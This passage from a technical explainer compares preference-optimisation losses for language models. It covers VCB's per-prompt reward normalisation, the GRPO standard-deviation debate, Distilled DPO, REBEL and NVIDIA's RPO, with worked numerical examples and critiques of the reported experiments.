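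Within each prompt, VCB keeps the order of the rewards and the relative sizes of the gaps between them. The subtraction removes the reward level, and the division by s(x) removes differences in reward scale between prompts.

### Three responses worked through

If the three responses in the earlier example, with rewards of 0.1, 0.85 and 0.9, are the whole sample for their prompt, their rewards have a mean of 0.617 and a standard deviation of 0.366. The last two columns of the table show the factor by which the best policy would multiply the reference policy's odds of the better response at β = 0.05, the value Mao and colleagues used in their experiments.

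| Pair | Reward gap | Normalised gap | Change in odds, VCB | Change in odds without the division |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| y3 against y1 | 0.80 | 2.19 | about 10^19 | 9 million |
| y2 against y1 | 0.75 | 2.05 | about 6 × 10^17 | 3 million |
| y3 against y2 | 0.05 | 0.14 | 15 | 2.7 |

VCB corrects the fault in the example, where DPO with hard labels left y2 halfway between the other two responses. If VCB takes a plain average over the three pairs, its first step pushes the implicit rewards of y3 and y2 up in proportion to 0.77 and 0.64, and that of y1 down in proportion to 1.41. The targets are also consistent with one another, since 2.05 and 0.14 add up to 2.19. They always add up because they all come from one score per response.

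The near-tie between y2 and y3 is less reassuring, because a reward difference of 0.05 still shifts the odds 15-fold. If the reference policy considered the two equally likely, the best policy would choose y3 over y2 about 94% of the time. Mao and colleagues write that under VCB "responses with comparable rewards will have similar generation probabilities", but this does not hold for their own example at their own β, because VCB divides the reward by β · s(x), or 0.018, instead of by 0.05.

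Suppose the responses to another prompt score 0.80, 0.95 and 0.96. All three are good, and the best is only 0.16 above the worst. Every gap is a fifth of its size for the previous prompt, and so is the standard deviation, at 0.073, so the normalised gaps are still 2.19, 2.05 and 0.14. VCB therefore trains the policy to separate these good answers as sharply as it separates a bad answer from two good ones. If VCB did not divide by the standard deviation, the odds of the best response against the worst would rise about 25-fold for this prompt, compared with 9 million-fold for the previous one.

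For an even number n of responses whose rewards are not all equal, the normalised gap between the best and the worst always lies between 2 and √(2n). That range is 2 to 4 with 8 responses and 2 to 5.7 with 16. The best-to-worst target is therefore roughly the same size for every prompt, whether the rewards differ greatly or hardly at all. With only two responses, the standard deviation is half the gap, so the target is 2 whatever the rewards are. VCB then keeps only the order, as IPO does, so it needs at least three responses per prompt to retain any information about reward magnitudes.

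### Sampling, scoring and weighting

Mao and colleagues generate 8 responses to each Anthropic-HH prompt and 16 to each TL;DR prompt with the fine-tuned model, then score them all with their reward model. VCB compares every pair of responses to the same prompt, which makes 28 pairs per Anthropic-HH prompt and 120 per TL;DR prompt.

Mao and colleagues trained VCB offline. They explain that they lacked the computing power to sample from the policy during training, because its changing weights would have made it hard to use fast inference software. Generating the responses took 73 GPU-hours for Anthropic-HH and 54 for TL;DR, and VCB training took another 70 and 55. DPO training took the same time on the same responses, while PPO needed 240 and 220 GPU-hours. VCB therefore used less GPU time than PPO and no more than DPO with a reward model's labels. Unlike VCB, however, DPO can also train directly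 on human preference pairs, without a reward model or sampling.

To combine the pairs, Mao and colleagues use a log-sum-exp instead of an average. If l is the squared error on one pair, the loss for the prompt is

λ log( sum over pairs of exp(l/λ) ),

with λ = 0.2. This works like a soft maximum, in which the pairs with the largest errors dominate. In the example, all implicit rewards start at zero, so the initial squared errors are 4.78, 4.20 and 0.02. The log-sum-exp gives about 95% of the weight to y3 against y1, about 5% to y2 against y1, and almost nothing to the near-tie. The near-tie starts to count only after training has reduced the other two errors.

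Mao and colleagues argue that with many responses per prompt, most pairs are easy, so averaging over them would slow training. When they tried a plain average, the win rate according to a reward model did not fall, but the win rate according to GPT-4 fell markedly. Changing λ made almost no difference, so a small discrepancy between the paper's equations and its sample code probably matters little. The code halves each squared error, which is equivalent to doubling λ to 0.4 and halving the whole loss.

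The result for the plain average complicates the comparison with DPO. Mao and colleagues say that the ranking of responses is the only difference between VCB's pipeline and those of the order-based methods, but they do not state whether DPO's losses also went through a log-sum-exp. If not, part of VCB's advantage in the GPT-4 evaluation may come from the extra weight on hard pairs rather than from reward magnitudes.

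### Dividing by the standard deviation

Mao and colleagues say that dividing by s(x) evens out differences in reward distributions between prompts and so stabilises training, but they do not report a run without the division. Dividing is reasonable if a reward model's unit varies arbitrarily between prompts, for instance if it spreads its scores for poems ten times as widely as its scores for recipes for no good reason. But some differences in spread are real. Whitfill and Slocum's dangerous medical error should count for more than a small flaw in style, and VCB would remove that difference even if a reward model captured it perfectly.

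Researchers have argued about the same division in group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), an online reinforcement-learning method from the AI company DeepSeek, which used it to train the reasoning model R1. GRPO samples a group of responses to each prompt and gives each one an "advantage":

advantage = (reward − mean reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards.

It then raises the probability of responses with positive advantages and lowers that of the others. With a plain average over pairs, VCB's first update also changes each response's log-probability in proportion to its advantage, which is where the values 0.77, 0.64 and −1.41 came from.

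Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, object that dividing by the standard deviation creates a "question-level difficulty bias". Their rewards are 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, so the standard deviation is small when nearly all answers to a question are right or nearly all are wrong. Dividing by it gives those questions more weight. They note that reinforcement learning often normalises advantages, but usually over a whole batch, which treats all questions alike. Their variant, Dr. GRPO (for "GRPO Done Right"), leaves out the division. In their tests it kept reasoning performance about the same and made incorrect answers much shorter. These results are little evidence about the effect of dividing by the standard deviation, because Dr. GRPO also removes a division by response length, to which Liu and colleagues attribute the longer incorrect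 answers in the original method.

Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, work out the size of the effect for right-or-wrong rewards. The update on each question points from wrong answers towards right ones, and is multiplied by the standard deviation of the rewards in GRPO and by the square of the standard deviation in Dr. GRPO. With 8 answers, the standard deviation is 0.5 if four are correct and 0.33 if only one is. The harder question therefore gets 66% of the evenly split question's multiplier under GRPO and 44% under Dr. GRPO. GRPO's division by the standard deviation favours very hard and very easy questions only in comparison with Dr. GRPO, and a question with a more even split still gets the larger multiplier. On a set of 215,608 maths problems, they calculate that the division raises the share of the training signal from extreme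 questions from 13.9% to 24.7%. This could be useful, because in their simulated training run GRPO improved on the hardest questions while Dr. GRPO stalled.

With graded rewards, such as those VCB uses, the division can also hide the difference between large and small gaps. This cannot happen with right-or-wrong rewards, because the gap between a good and a bad answer is always 1. Weng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training*, give the example of two groups with rewards of 0, 0.5 and 1 and of 0.45, 0.5 and 0.55. The gaps in the first group are ten times as large, but after the division both groups have the same advantages. They therefore skip the division and multiply all advantages by a fixed 6. In one run with a 7-billion-parameter model, the model then improved faster and reached a higher peak, both in the training reward and on a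 test of instruction-following. Weng and colleagues present this run as a diagnostic rather than a main result, but it is the closest thing to the test that VCB lacks.

*Pref-GRPO* (2025), a paper on image generators, also argues that dividing near-identical scores by a tiny standard deviation creates an "illusory advantage", which teaches the model to exploit quirks of the reward model. It discards the score magnitudes and trains instead on how often each image wins pairwise comparisons. VCB's targets have the same weakness. When a prompt's responses are equally good, their scores differ only by the reward model's errors, and dividing by the standard deviation makes those errors look as large as real differences in quality.

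*Why GRPO Needs Normalization* (Ge, Liang and colleagues, 2026) gives the best defence of the division, showing that it acts as an adaptive step size. For right-or-wrong rewards, and under simplifying assumptions about the policy, the paper proves that the variance of a question's rewards limits how sharply its objective curves, so training can safely take larger steps when the variance is low. With a 1.5-billion-parameter model on grade-school maths, GRPO's accuracy after 300 steps was about 3 points higher on easy questions and 7 points higher on hard ones with the division than without it, though the lead narrowed later. GRPO also outperformed a version that divided by one standard deviation for the whole batch. With a 7-billion-parameter model that could already solve most of its training questions, the three versions were indistinguishable.

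This defence does not apply to VCB. The objective that Ge and colleagues study has no KL penalty, so the optimal policy always gives the correct answer, with or without the division. The division affects how quickly training reaches that policy and which questions improve first. In VCB, the division changes the optimal policy itself, because s(x) is part of its formula. Even with unlimited training and a perfectly flexible model, VCB would treat small differences on one prompt like large differences on another. Dividing every gap by a single standard deviation for the whole dataset would avoid this, because it is equivalent to choosing a different β.

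### VCB against DPO

Mao and colleagues tested VCB on the 2.8-billion-parameter version of Pythia, an open language model. They built their reward model on DeBERTa-v3-large, a smaller network for analysing text. They compared VCB with seven baselines: the fine-tuned model without further training, RRHF, SLiC, DPO, IPO, PPO, and ReST, which fine-tunes a model on its own high-reward responses. DPO did best of the seven, and the table compares it with VCB.

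| Judge | Anthropic-HH | TL;DR |
|---|---|---|
| Public reward model | VCB 58.7%, DPO 41.3% | VCB 56.4%, DPO 43.6% |
| GPT-4 | VCB ahead by 6.5 points | VCB ahead by 20.9 points |
| Two people | VCB 37.5%, DPO 30.5%, ties 32.0% | VCB 45.5%, DPO 28.5%, ties 26.0% |

VCB won all six comparisons, so its lead does not depend on a single judge. But some judges deserve more trust than others.

The public reward model deserves the least trust. Its training data included both datasets, and it has the same DeBERTa architecture as the reward model that supplied VCB's targets, so the two probably make many of the same mistakes. VCB takes more detail from its reward model than DPO does, including the mistakes, and a public model with similar mistakes would score VCB higher for reproducing them. Mao and colleagues' experiment with sampling temperature gives another reason for caution. Lowering the temperature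 from 1 to 0.5, which makes responses less varied, greatly increased VCB's win rate according to the reward model, but GPT-4's verdicts hardly changed, and Mao and colleagues saw no notable improvement in the text.

GPT-4 has no such tie to the training data, but its verdicts can also be wrong. In one published example, the VCB model summarised a news article about Russia's sale of an air-defence system to Iran. The article reported fears that the system could protect nuclear sites, but the summary described concerns about "its possible use for nuclear arms". GPT-4 praised the summary for accurately capturing the main issues. DPO's summary also had errors. For the dialogues, Mao and colleagues asked GPT-4 to assess possible adverse effects on people and society and did not mention helpfulness, so that test gives more weight to harmlessness.

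The human judges were two PhD students who did not know which model had written which response. The percentages are consistent with 200 verdicts per dataset, two on each of 100 prompts. On TL;DR, this gives 91 verdicts for VCB and 57 for DPO, a difference that would rarely arise by chance. On Anthropic-HH, the count is 75 to 61, and a difference at least that large would arise by chance about a quarter of the time even if all the verdicts were independent. Mao and colleagues describe the human test as only a check on GPT-4.

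The models trained on TL;DR also summarised news articles from CNN/DailyMail without further training. VCB's summaries won 54.3% of comparisons with DPO's and lost 37.8%. This 16.5-point margin is close to those on TL;DR, which suggests that the advantage is not limited to Reddit posts.

### Why the lead was larger on TL;DR

VCB won by a wider margin on TL;DR than on Anthropic-HH in both the GPT-4 and human evaluations. Mao and colleagues attribute this to their reward model, which matched human preferences 73.3% of the time on TL;DR and 67.8% on Anthropic-HH. They conclude that VCB benefits from a more accurate reward model.

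The quality of the reward model probably matters to VCB, but two datasets cannot establish this. They also differ in task, response length and number of samples per prompt, and the larger sample on TL;DR gives VCB more reward gaps to learn from. DPO took its labels from the same reward model, so greater accuracy would explain VCB's larger lead only if it helped VCB more than DPO. That is plausible, since reward scores can rank responses correctly but have the wrong magnitudes. A proper test would train both methods on one dataset with reward models of different quality.

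Mao and colleagues add that they cannot vouch for VCB's advantage on responses far from those where the reward model is reliable. Sampling from the fine-tuned model offers some protection during training, but the finished policy may still produce responses quite unlike any it was trained on.

### Unequal strength at the same β

The table of settings lists a single β, 0.05, for each dataset. Mao and colleagues tried several values for VCB on Anthropic-HH and found 0.05 best, although the differences were small. They report no such search for DPO or IPO, so the comparison may favour VCB.

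The same β also has different effects in different methods. VCB divides by the standard deviation, which fixes the typical size of its targets in advance. For 8 responses, the root-mean-square target over all pairs is always 1.5, three times IPO's target of 0.5. At equal β, VCB therefore moves the policy much further from the reference than IPO does, at least if training comes close to the targets. Under the public reward model, VCB beat IPO by 60.4% to 39.6% on Anthropic-HH and by 59.1% to 40.9% on TL;DR. IPO's loss is also a squared error and differs from VCB's mainly in having a constant target. This would make IPO the ideal comparison if the targets were similar in size, but VCB's lead could come from the reward gaps, the larger targets, or both. The result does suggest that the squared error alone did not put VCB ahead of DPO, since IPO did slightly worse against VCB than DPO did.

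A comparison at equal distance from the reference policy avoids some of this difficulty. After every 200 training steps, Mao and colleagues measured each policy's average reward and its KL divergence from the reference policy on 500 test prompts from Anthropic-HH. VCB reached a high reward at a relatively low divergence, while DPO diverged further. This is one of the better results for VCB because it suggests that VCB did not win only by moving further from the reference policy. The evidence is weaker because the rewards are a reward model's scores, which VCB was trained to reproduce, and because the comparison includes only one β for each method. DPO with a larger β would have stayed closer to the reference policy, but nobody knows how much reward it would have lost.

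DPO also produced the longest responses on Anthropic-HH. All the methods with a KL penalty made responses longer than the fine-tuned model's, but the increase was smaller for VCB and PPO. Since model judges tend to favour long answers, length probably did not help VCB against DPO on this dataset, and may have hurt it. On TL;DR, however, GPT-4 was instructed to look for concise summaries, and Mao and colleagues do not report lengths, so shorter summaries may have contributed to VCB's lead of 20.9 points.

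VCB's responses were somewhat more varied than DPO's. Mao and colleagues sampled 8 responses per test prompt, and VCB scored 0.552 on a length-adjusted measure of distinct wording, compared with 0.516 for DPO. Responses to the same prompt also had less overlap in two-word sequences with VCB (0.331) than with DPO (0.360). But IPO, which ignores reward gaps, produced responses nearly as varied as VCB's (0.545 and 0.335 on the two measures), so the reward gaps are unlikely to explain much of the difference between VCB and DPO.

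According to the public reward model, VCB won 77.8% of comparisons against PPO on Anthropic-HH and 78.4% on TL;DR. The wide margin is probably due more to this version of PPO than to offline methods in general. This version sampled 8 or 16 responses at a time and learned only from the best one, which Mao and colleagues cite as one reason for its poor performance.

### The misalignment check

Mao and colleagues ran another experiment to test directly whether VCB fixes the problem in the three-response example. Each trained model wrote 8 responses to every test prompt in Anthropic-HH. The researchers then checked all pairs of responses, counting a pair as misaligned unless the one with the higher reward also had the higher log-ratio, log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)).

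| Model | Misaligned pairs |
|---|---|
| Fine-tuned model | 38.3% |
| RRHF | 31.1% |
| SLiC | 30.8% |
| PPO | 27.8% |
| DPO | 22.2% |
| IPO | 22.1% |
| VCB | 20.8% |

The figure for the fine-tuned model cannot be right under this definition. That model is the reference policy, so its log-ratio is log 1, or zero, for every response. Every pair is therefore tied and should count as misaligned. If ties were left out, there would be no pairs to count, and if they were broken at random, the rate would be about 50%. Perhaps Mao and colleagues used the plain log-probability, log π(y|x), at least for this model. A rate of 38.3% would then mean that the fine-tuned model already tends to give better responses higher probabilities. If they did the same for the other models, every rate in the table would be based on log-probabilities instead of the log-ratios in the definition.

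Even taken at face value, the check cannot detect the fault it was designed to find. In the example, hard-label DPO puts y1, y2 and y3 in the right order and gets only the spacing wrong, so it would score perfectly on a count of order errors. VCB is meant to make implicit reward gaps proportional to reward gaps, and the obvious test is to plot one against the other. Mao and colleagues report no such measurement, so it is unknown how close their trained models came to the targets. At β = 0.05, the log-ratios of the best and worst responses to a prompt should differ by at least 40. Summaries were limited to 72 tokens, so even if the best response's log-ratio rose by 20 and the worst's fell by 20, each token's log-probability would have to shift by at least 0.28 on average. A single pass through the data may not achieve that.

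### Replication

The evidence for VCB's advantage over DPO comes from one paper that tested one small model. Mao and colleagues list the model's size and the lack of online sampling among their limitations. No one appears to have published a replication since, on a model of the same size or larger. The closest later experiments, by Sun and colleagues at NVIDIA, test related losses that do not divide by each prompt's standard deviation.

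## Other losses that match the reward gap

Leaving out VCB's division by s(x) gives a simpler loss:

L = ( β log(π_θ(y1|x) / π_ref(y1|x)) − β log(π_θ(y2|x) / π_ref(y2|x)) − (r(x, y1) − r(x, y2)) )².

The target is now the reward model's own gap. Targets are small when a prompt's responses all score about the same and large when one answer is dangerous. The loss therefore keeps the reward order, the gap and the scale across prompts, as far as the reward model has them right. Like VCB, it drops the reward level.

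Several groups arrived at this loss or a similar one in the first half of 2024, for different reasons. Fisch, Zayats and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation*, wanted to stop DPO from overfitting. Gao, Chang and colleagues (2024), in *REBEL*, wanted a simpler replacement for PPO. NVIDIA's *Nemotron-4 340B Technical Report* (2024) describes a version that replaces the squared error with a different distance, and the company used it to train a 340-billion-parameter model.

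### Distilled DPO

Azar and colleagues had already shown that hard labels drive DPO's implicit reward gaps towards infinity. Fisch and colleagues assume that each response appears in only one pair and that the policy can set every probability separately. They show that the DPO loss then reaches its lowest value whenever every rejected response has zero probability and every preferred response has a probability above zero, however small. A policy can therefore minimise the loss while giving almost all its probability to text that appears nowhere in the data.

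Fisch and colleagues illustrate the problem with a policy that picks each word independently of the others. Its vocabulary is "the", "cat", "dog" and "sat", which start equally likely, and the data contain one pair, in which "the cat sat" beats "the dog sat". The responses differ by one word, so DPO makes "cat" more likely and "dog" less likely. The probability of "the cat sat" rises from 1.6% to 2.2%, then falls towards zero as the policy shifts to "cat cat cat". They prove that training such a policy generally moves probability towards repetitions of the word that most distinguishes the preferred response, and that preferred responses lose the most probability when they closely resemble the rejected ones.

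Their remedy, Distilled DPO, is named after distillation, which means training one model to reproduce another's outputs. Developers train a reward model on the preference pairs, score the responses in those pairs once, and fit the policy to the score gaps with the squared loss above. Because the scores are finite, the targets are too. The reward model learns from the same hard labels as DPO, so the benefit must come from its regularisation, as Azar and colleagues argued for RLHF, or from its size, since it can be much larger than the policy.

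Fisch and colleagues prove that a policy which minimises this loss also maximises the RLHF objective. The reward need not follow the Bradley-Terry model, but the data must cover every possible pair of responses to every prompt. This is a strong condition, since real datasets contain only a handful of responses per prompt. In the four-word example, matching a reward gap of 1 at β = 0.1 on the single pair would still push "the cat sat" down to about 0.004%, because the loss fixes only the ratio between the two responses' probabilities. Full coverage would prevent this, because the data would then include "cat cat cat" with its own low score.

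### Training against several reward models

A policy that matches a reward model's gaps also matches its mistakes. Fisch and colleagues therefore propose a pessimistic version with a set of plausible reward models. For each policy, they calculate

average reward of the policy − average reward of the reference policy − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

under every reward model in the set and take the lowest result. The best policy is the one whose lowest result is highest. A small set may contain no good reward model, but in a very large set some reward model will penalise almost any change, which leaves the policy close to the reference.

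According to their Theorem 2, the solution is the policy closest to the reference policy in forward KL among those that are optimal for some reward model in the set. Forward KL is the average of log(π_ref(y|x) / π(y|x)) over the reference policy's responses. The result holds only if the set includes mixtures of its members. For example, if the set contains only two reward models that rank all responses in opposite orders, the policy with the best worst case is the reference policy, which is optimal for neither.

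In practice, the loss is the smallest of the squared losses for the individual reward models, plus a multiple of the forward KL. Training therefore moves the policy towards whichever reward model it already matches best. The forward KL becomes very large when the policy gives almost no probability to text that the reference policy often produces, so it also discourages the kind of collapse in the four-word example.

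The experiments test the effect of preference data that favour responses of a certain length. Fisch and colleagues trained an "oracle" reward model on the TL;DR comparisons, relabelled the pairs with it, and selected training sets of 30,000 pairs in which the longer summary won between 20% and 80% of the time. The oracle, which tended to favour longer summaries, then scored the trained policies.

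When the longer summary won half the time or less, every method with distillation outperformed DPO and IPO. The best was usually an ensemble of five reward models, each trained on a subset with a different length bias. When the longer summary won more than 60% of the time, distillation from a single reward model did best. DPO with an added forward KL term but no reward model did no better than the distilled versions, which suggests much of the improvement came from distillation.

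The ensemble's success depended partly on knowing which bias to expect. Policies trained on data that favoured short summaries often ended up closest to reward models with the opposite bias, which existed only because the researchers had deliberately varied length. An ensemble of checkpoints from one reward model's training gave no gain. The benefit was also small on Anthropic's helpfulness data, to which the researchers added no bias. With Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra as judge, the ensemble version beat DPO by 49.7% to 46.9%, and the version with a single reward model tied with DPO at 48.2% each.

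### REBEL and the moving reference policy

REBEL (regression to relative reward based reinforcement learning) repeats the squared-loss regression in rounds. In each round, the current policy generates one response to each prompt, and a second response comes from the same policy or another source, such as an existing dataset. The reward model scores both responses, and training fits the policy to the gap between their scores. π_ref is the policy from the previous round, not the original fine-tuned model.

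In REBEL, an exact fit in each round multiplies each response's probability by exp(r/β) and rescales the results to add up to one. T rounds therefore give the same policy as a single round with a penalty of β/T. In the first example, with responses A, B and C and β = 1, one round raises the probability of B from 0.3 to 0.59 and a second raises it to 0.81, the same as a single round at β = 0.5. Further rounds bring it towards 1. So β controls the size of each step, and nothing in the loss keeps the final policy near the original model.

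With exact fits, REBEL is the same as mirror descent, a standard optimisation method. Its average reward improves steadily, and the remaining shortfall shrinks in proportion to 1/T. Real fits have errors, so Gao and colleagues also prove a guarantee that allows for them. Let ε be a bound on the average squared error of each round's fit, measured on the kind of responses used for training. Then at least one of the T policies falls short of any chosen comparison policy by no more than the order of

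√(1/T) + √(C · ε).

Here C is the largest ratio of a response's probability under the comparison policy to its probability under the source of the second responses. The bound matches the strongest known results of its kind and requires accuracy only on average over the training distribution. But C can be enormous for long texts. If the comparison policy gives every token of a 100-token response a probability 10% higher than the source does, the ratio for the whole response is about 14,000 and the second term is about 117√ε. The theorem shows that REBEL needs training responses that resemble good ones, but it guarantees little about a particular language model.

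Gao and colleagues also show that an older algorithm, natural policy gradient, amounts to one approximate step towards solving REBEL's regression. Natural policy gradient limits how much each update changes the policy's outputs, which requires a matrix with a row and a column for every parameter. Such a matrix is impractical for a model with billions of parameters, while REBEL needs only ordinary gradient descent.

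They criticise Mao and colleagues for keeping the original reference policy throughout. They argue that in repeated training the policy could move around within a fixed distance of its starting point without steadily improving. This is a fair objection to running VCB in rounds, but Mao and colleagues trained on one fixed set of responses. A fixed reference policy also keeps the balance between reward and divergence that the RLHF objective specifies.

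In summarisation tests on TL;DR with a model of 2.8 billion parameters, GPT-4 preferred REBEL's summaries to human-written ones 70.2% of the time, against 67.4% for PPO. At 6.9 billion parameters, the two methods were almost level. REBEL used less memory than PPO because it does not train a second network to predict rewards. Gao and colleagues also ran three rounds of REBEL starting from an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, each over a whole dataset, pairing the best and worst of five responses. The score on Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult chat prompts, rose from 22.3 to 34.5 in the first round, then fell to 30.4 in the second and 30.0 in the third. They suspect the model overfitted to the training prompts.

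REBEL can also handle cyclic preferences, where people prefer a to b, b to c and c to a, which no reward function can represent. Gao and colleagues replace each response's reward with a score for how often it would beat responses from the current policy, and recalculate the score as the policy changes. The goal is a policy that no other policy beats more than half the time.

### Reward-aware Preference Optimization in Nemotron-4

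Most of NVIDIA's preference pairs were synthetic, with a reward model choosing the winner. NVIDIA used reward gaps because some rejected responses were only slightly worse than the preferred ones, while others were far worse. According to NVIDIA, DPO widens the implicit gap in both cases, which leads to overfitting and "unlearning" of good rejected responses. In its DPO runs, the probabilities of preferred and rejected responses both fell, and gains on one benchmark usually came with losses on others. NVIDIA added a small supervised fine-tuning loss on the preferred responses to try to limit these problems.

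Reward-aware Preference Optimization (RPO) replaces DPO's open-ended goal with a target. Let d be the gap between the implicit rewards of the preferred and rejected responses, and let t = η · (r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l)), where η is a constant that scales the reward model's scores. NVIDIA's loss is

σ(t) log(σ(t) / σ(d)) + (1 − σ(t)) log((1 − σ(t)) / (1 − σ(d))).

This loss is the KL divergence between two Bernoulli distributions, one with the preference probability given by the reward gap and the other with the probability given by the policy's implicit rewards. It is zero when d equals t.

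NVIDIA started with its DPO-trained model and ran three rounds of RPO, using the model from each round as the starting point and reference policy for the next. It used a dataset of 300,000 examples, set η to 1, and kept a small fine-tuning loss term.

| Benchmark | After DPO | RPO round 1 | RPO round 2 | RPO round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench (conversation, out of 10) | 7.90 | 8.21 | 8.31 | 8.22 |
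| MMLU (general knowledge, %) | 78.4 | 78.5 | 78.6 | 78.7 |
| GSM8K (school maths, %) | 88.5 | 91.1 | 91.8 | 92.3 |
| HumanEval (programming, %) | 67.1 | 70.7 | 68.3 | 73.2 |
| IFEval (following exact instructions, %) | 61.7 | 78.2 | 79.9 | 79.9 |

Every score was higher after the third round than after DPO, and most of the improvement came in the first round. It's unclear how much of the improvement was due to the loss. The DPO stage used 160,000 examples with stricter quality filtering, and NVIDIA does not report a run that continued with DPO on the larger dataset. The gain of more than 16 points on IFEval could easily have come from the data.

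NVIDIA kept using RPO. *Llama-Nemotron* (2025) reports that two rounds of online RPO raised a 49-billion-parameter model's Arena-Hard score from 69.1 to 88.1. NVIDIA trained the smallest model in that family with offline RPO and the largest with GRPO instead.

### DPO, IPO and RLOO as special cases

Sun and colleagues later generalised RPO into a framework where the loss is a distance between the implicit gap d and a target gap t. The distance can be the KL divergence above or half the squared error, ½(d − t)².

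DPO is the KL case with an infinite target. As t grows, σ(t) approaches 1, the second term of the KL loss vanishes, and the first becomes −log σ(d), which is the DPO loss. With a finite target, the KL loss equals the soft-label DPO loss with p = σ(t), minus a term that does not depend on the policy. NVIDIA's version of RPO is therefore DPO with soft labels from a reward model. IPO is the squared case with a target of 0.5 for every pair.

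| Method | Distance | Target gap | Information kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, hard labels | KL | Infinite | Order |
| IPO | Squared | 0.5 | Order |
| RPO in Nemotron-4 | KL | η times the reward gap | Order, gap, scale across prompts |
| Distilled DPO, REBEL | Squared | The reward gap | Order, gap, scale across prompts |
| VCB | Squared | The reward gap divided by s(x) | Order, relative gaps within a prompt |

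Fisch and colleagues point out an odd consequence of a constant target. Suppose the data contain two comparisons: y3 beats y2, and y2 beats y1. IPO gives each pair a gap of 0.5, so y3 ends up 1.0 above y1. Adding a third comparison, in which y3 beats y1, should strengthen the case for y3, but it shrinks that gap to 0.67, because the target for the new pair is also 0.5 and the three targets cannot all be met. With a reward model, the target for y3 over y1 is the sum of the other two, so adding the third pair does not change the gap.

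Constant targets are still in use. *ξ-DPO* (Fan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) minimises the distance between gaps and a target margin, which it sets from the distribution of gaps at the start of training. It uses no reference policy.

The framework also connects these losses to reinforcement learning. REINFORCE leave-one-out (RLOO) is an online method that samples K responses to a prompt and scores each one as

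R = r(x, y) − β log(π_θ(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)).

RLOO raises or lowers each response's log-probability in proportion to its R minus the average R of the other responses. The squared loss can use the same subtraction for K responses. It takes each response's implicit reward minus the others' average implicit reward, does the same for the actual rewards, and squares the difference between the two results. The partition function cancels, as it does for pairs. When η is 1 and the responses come from the current policy, the gradient of this loss matches RLOO's update up to a constant factor. With rewards of 0.1, 0.85 and 0.9 and all implicit rewards at zero, both methods change the three log-probabilities in proportion to −0.775, 0.35 and 0.425.

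With two responses, the leave-one-out loss is the squared loss on their gap, so on fresh samples a gradient step on this regression is the same as a step of reinforcement learning. The equivalence does not extend to PPO, because PPO can assign credit to individual tokens, while these losses treat each response as a whole.

### Squared error and KL distance compared

If the policy can match every target, both distances lead to the same result, since each is zero only when d equals t. They differ in how training reaches that result and in what happens when the policy cannot match every target. The table shows the pull towards a larger gap, which is the negative slope of the loss with respect to d, for a pair whose implicit gap is still zero. In general, this pull is 1 − σ(d) for DPO, t − d for half the squared error and σ(t) − σ(d) for the KL distance.

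| Target gap | DPO | Half the squared error | KL distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.012 |
| 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.19 |
| 5 | 0.5 | 5 | 0.49 |

Both gap-matching losses pull only weakly on a near-tie, and they pull its implicit gap back if training pushes it past the target. If other examples have pushed the near-tie's implicit gap up to 1, DPO still widens it with a strength of 0.27, while the squared error pulls it back with a strength of 0.95 and the KL distance with a strength of 0.22. A reward gap can therefore protect a good response that narrowly lost. For targets up to about 1, the KL distance pulls roughly a quarter as hard as half the squared error, so the two losses give such pairs nearly the same relative weights.

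The squared error and the KL distance treat outlying scores differently. A target of 5 has as much influence as six targets of 0.8 under the squared error, but only about as much as two or three of them under the KL distance. Suppose a policy cannot tell ten pairs apart and so gives them all the same implicit gap. Nine have a target of 0.05, and the tenth has a target of 5 because of a scoring error. The squared error is lowest when the gap equals the average target, 0.55. The KL distance is lowest when the gap matches the average preference probability, which gives 0.24.

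This protection is a drawback if the large gap is real. The KL distance hardly distinguishes between targets above about 5, since the initial pull is 0.493 for a target of 5 and 0.49995 for a target of 10. Whitfill and Slocum's spelling mistake and dangerous medical error could therefore get almost equal weight even if a reward model scored the medical error as ten times as important. The squared error would preserve the difference, but a few extreme scores could then dominate training.

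Under the KL distance, the constant η determines how much of this compression occurs by setting which gaps count as large. At η = 20, a reward gap of 0.05 becomes a target of 1, with an initial pull of 0.23, while a gap of 0.8 becomes a target of 16, with practically the same pull as DPO. A high η makes the loss order-based again for all but the closest pairs. Under the squared error, η is redundant, because doubling it has the same effect on the best policy as halving β.

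A very small β also makes the reward gap serve as a weight on each pair instead of a target that training reaches. *Llama-Nemotron* gives β as 0.00001 and η as 3 for its 49-billion-parameter model, so matching a reward gap of 1 would require a log-ratio difference of 300,000 between two responses. No realistic training run would come near that, so the implicit gap stays close to zero.

Gao and colleagues left open whether a logarithmic loss would work better than the squared error. Sun and colleagues provide some evidence that it does. They trained Llama 3 models of 8 and 70 billion parameters with both losses, using two responses per prompt offline and four online. The table gives win rates against the fine-tuned starting model, measured by the reward model that served as ground truth.

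| Model and training | KL distance | Squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 8 billion, offline | 69.1% | 63.3% |
| 8 billion, online | 78.6% | 77.9% |
| 70 billion, offline | 78.7% | 72.1% |
| 70 billion, online | 85.7% | 78.5% |

The KL distance did better than the squared error in every case, although its lead for the smaller model online was only 0.7 points. With the larger model online, reward also rose faster under the KL distance while the policy diverged less from the reference, and several runs with the squared error crashed. Part of the KL distance's lead may come from tuning, because Sun and colleagues could adjust both β and η for it but only β for the squared error. The 70-billion-parameter results come from single runs. When scores from a reward model trained on the preference pairs replaced the ground-truth scores, the larger model's online win rates fell to 52.9% with the KL distance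 and 52.6% with the squared error.

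## Setting the level of the implicit reward: Cal-DPO

Gap-matching losses set the difference between two implicit rewards but not their level, and DPO also leaves the level free. Suppose β is 0.1, and training multiplies the preferred response's probability by e^10 and divides the rejected response's by e^10. Their implicit rewards are then 1 and −1. If training instead divides these probabilities by e^10 and e^30 respectively, the rewards are −1 and −3. In both cases the gap is 2 and the DPO loss is 0.13, but in the second case the model has become about 22,000 times less likely to write the response people preferred.

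Cal-DPO (calibrated direct preference optimisation) sets the level of the implicit reward by giving each response its own target. Xiao and colleagues designed it after training a 7-billion-parameter model on UltraFeedback with DPO. During that training, the gap between the implicit rewards of preferred and rejected responses kept growing, while the rewards of the preferred responses fell below zero.

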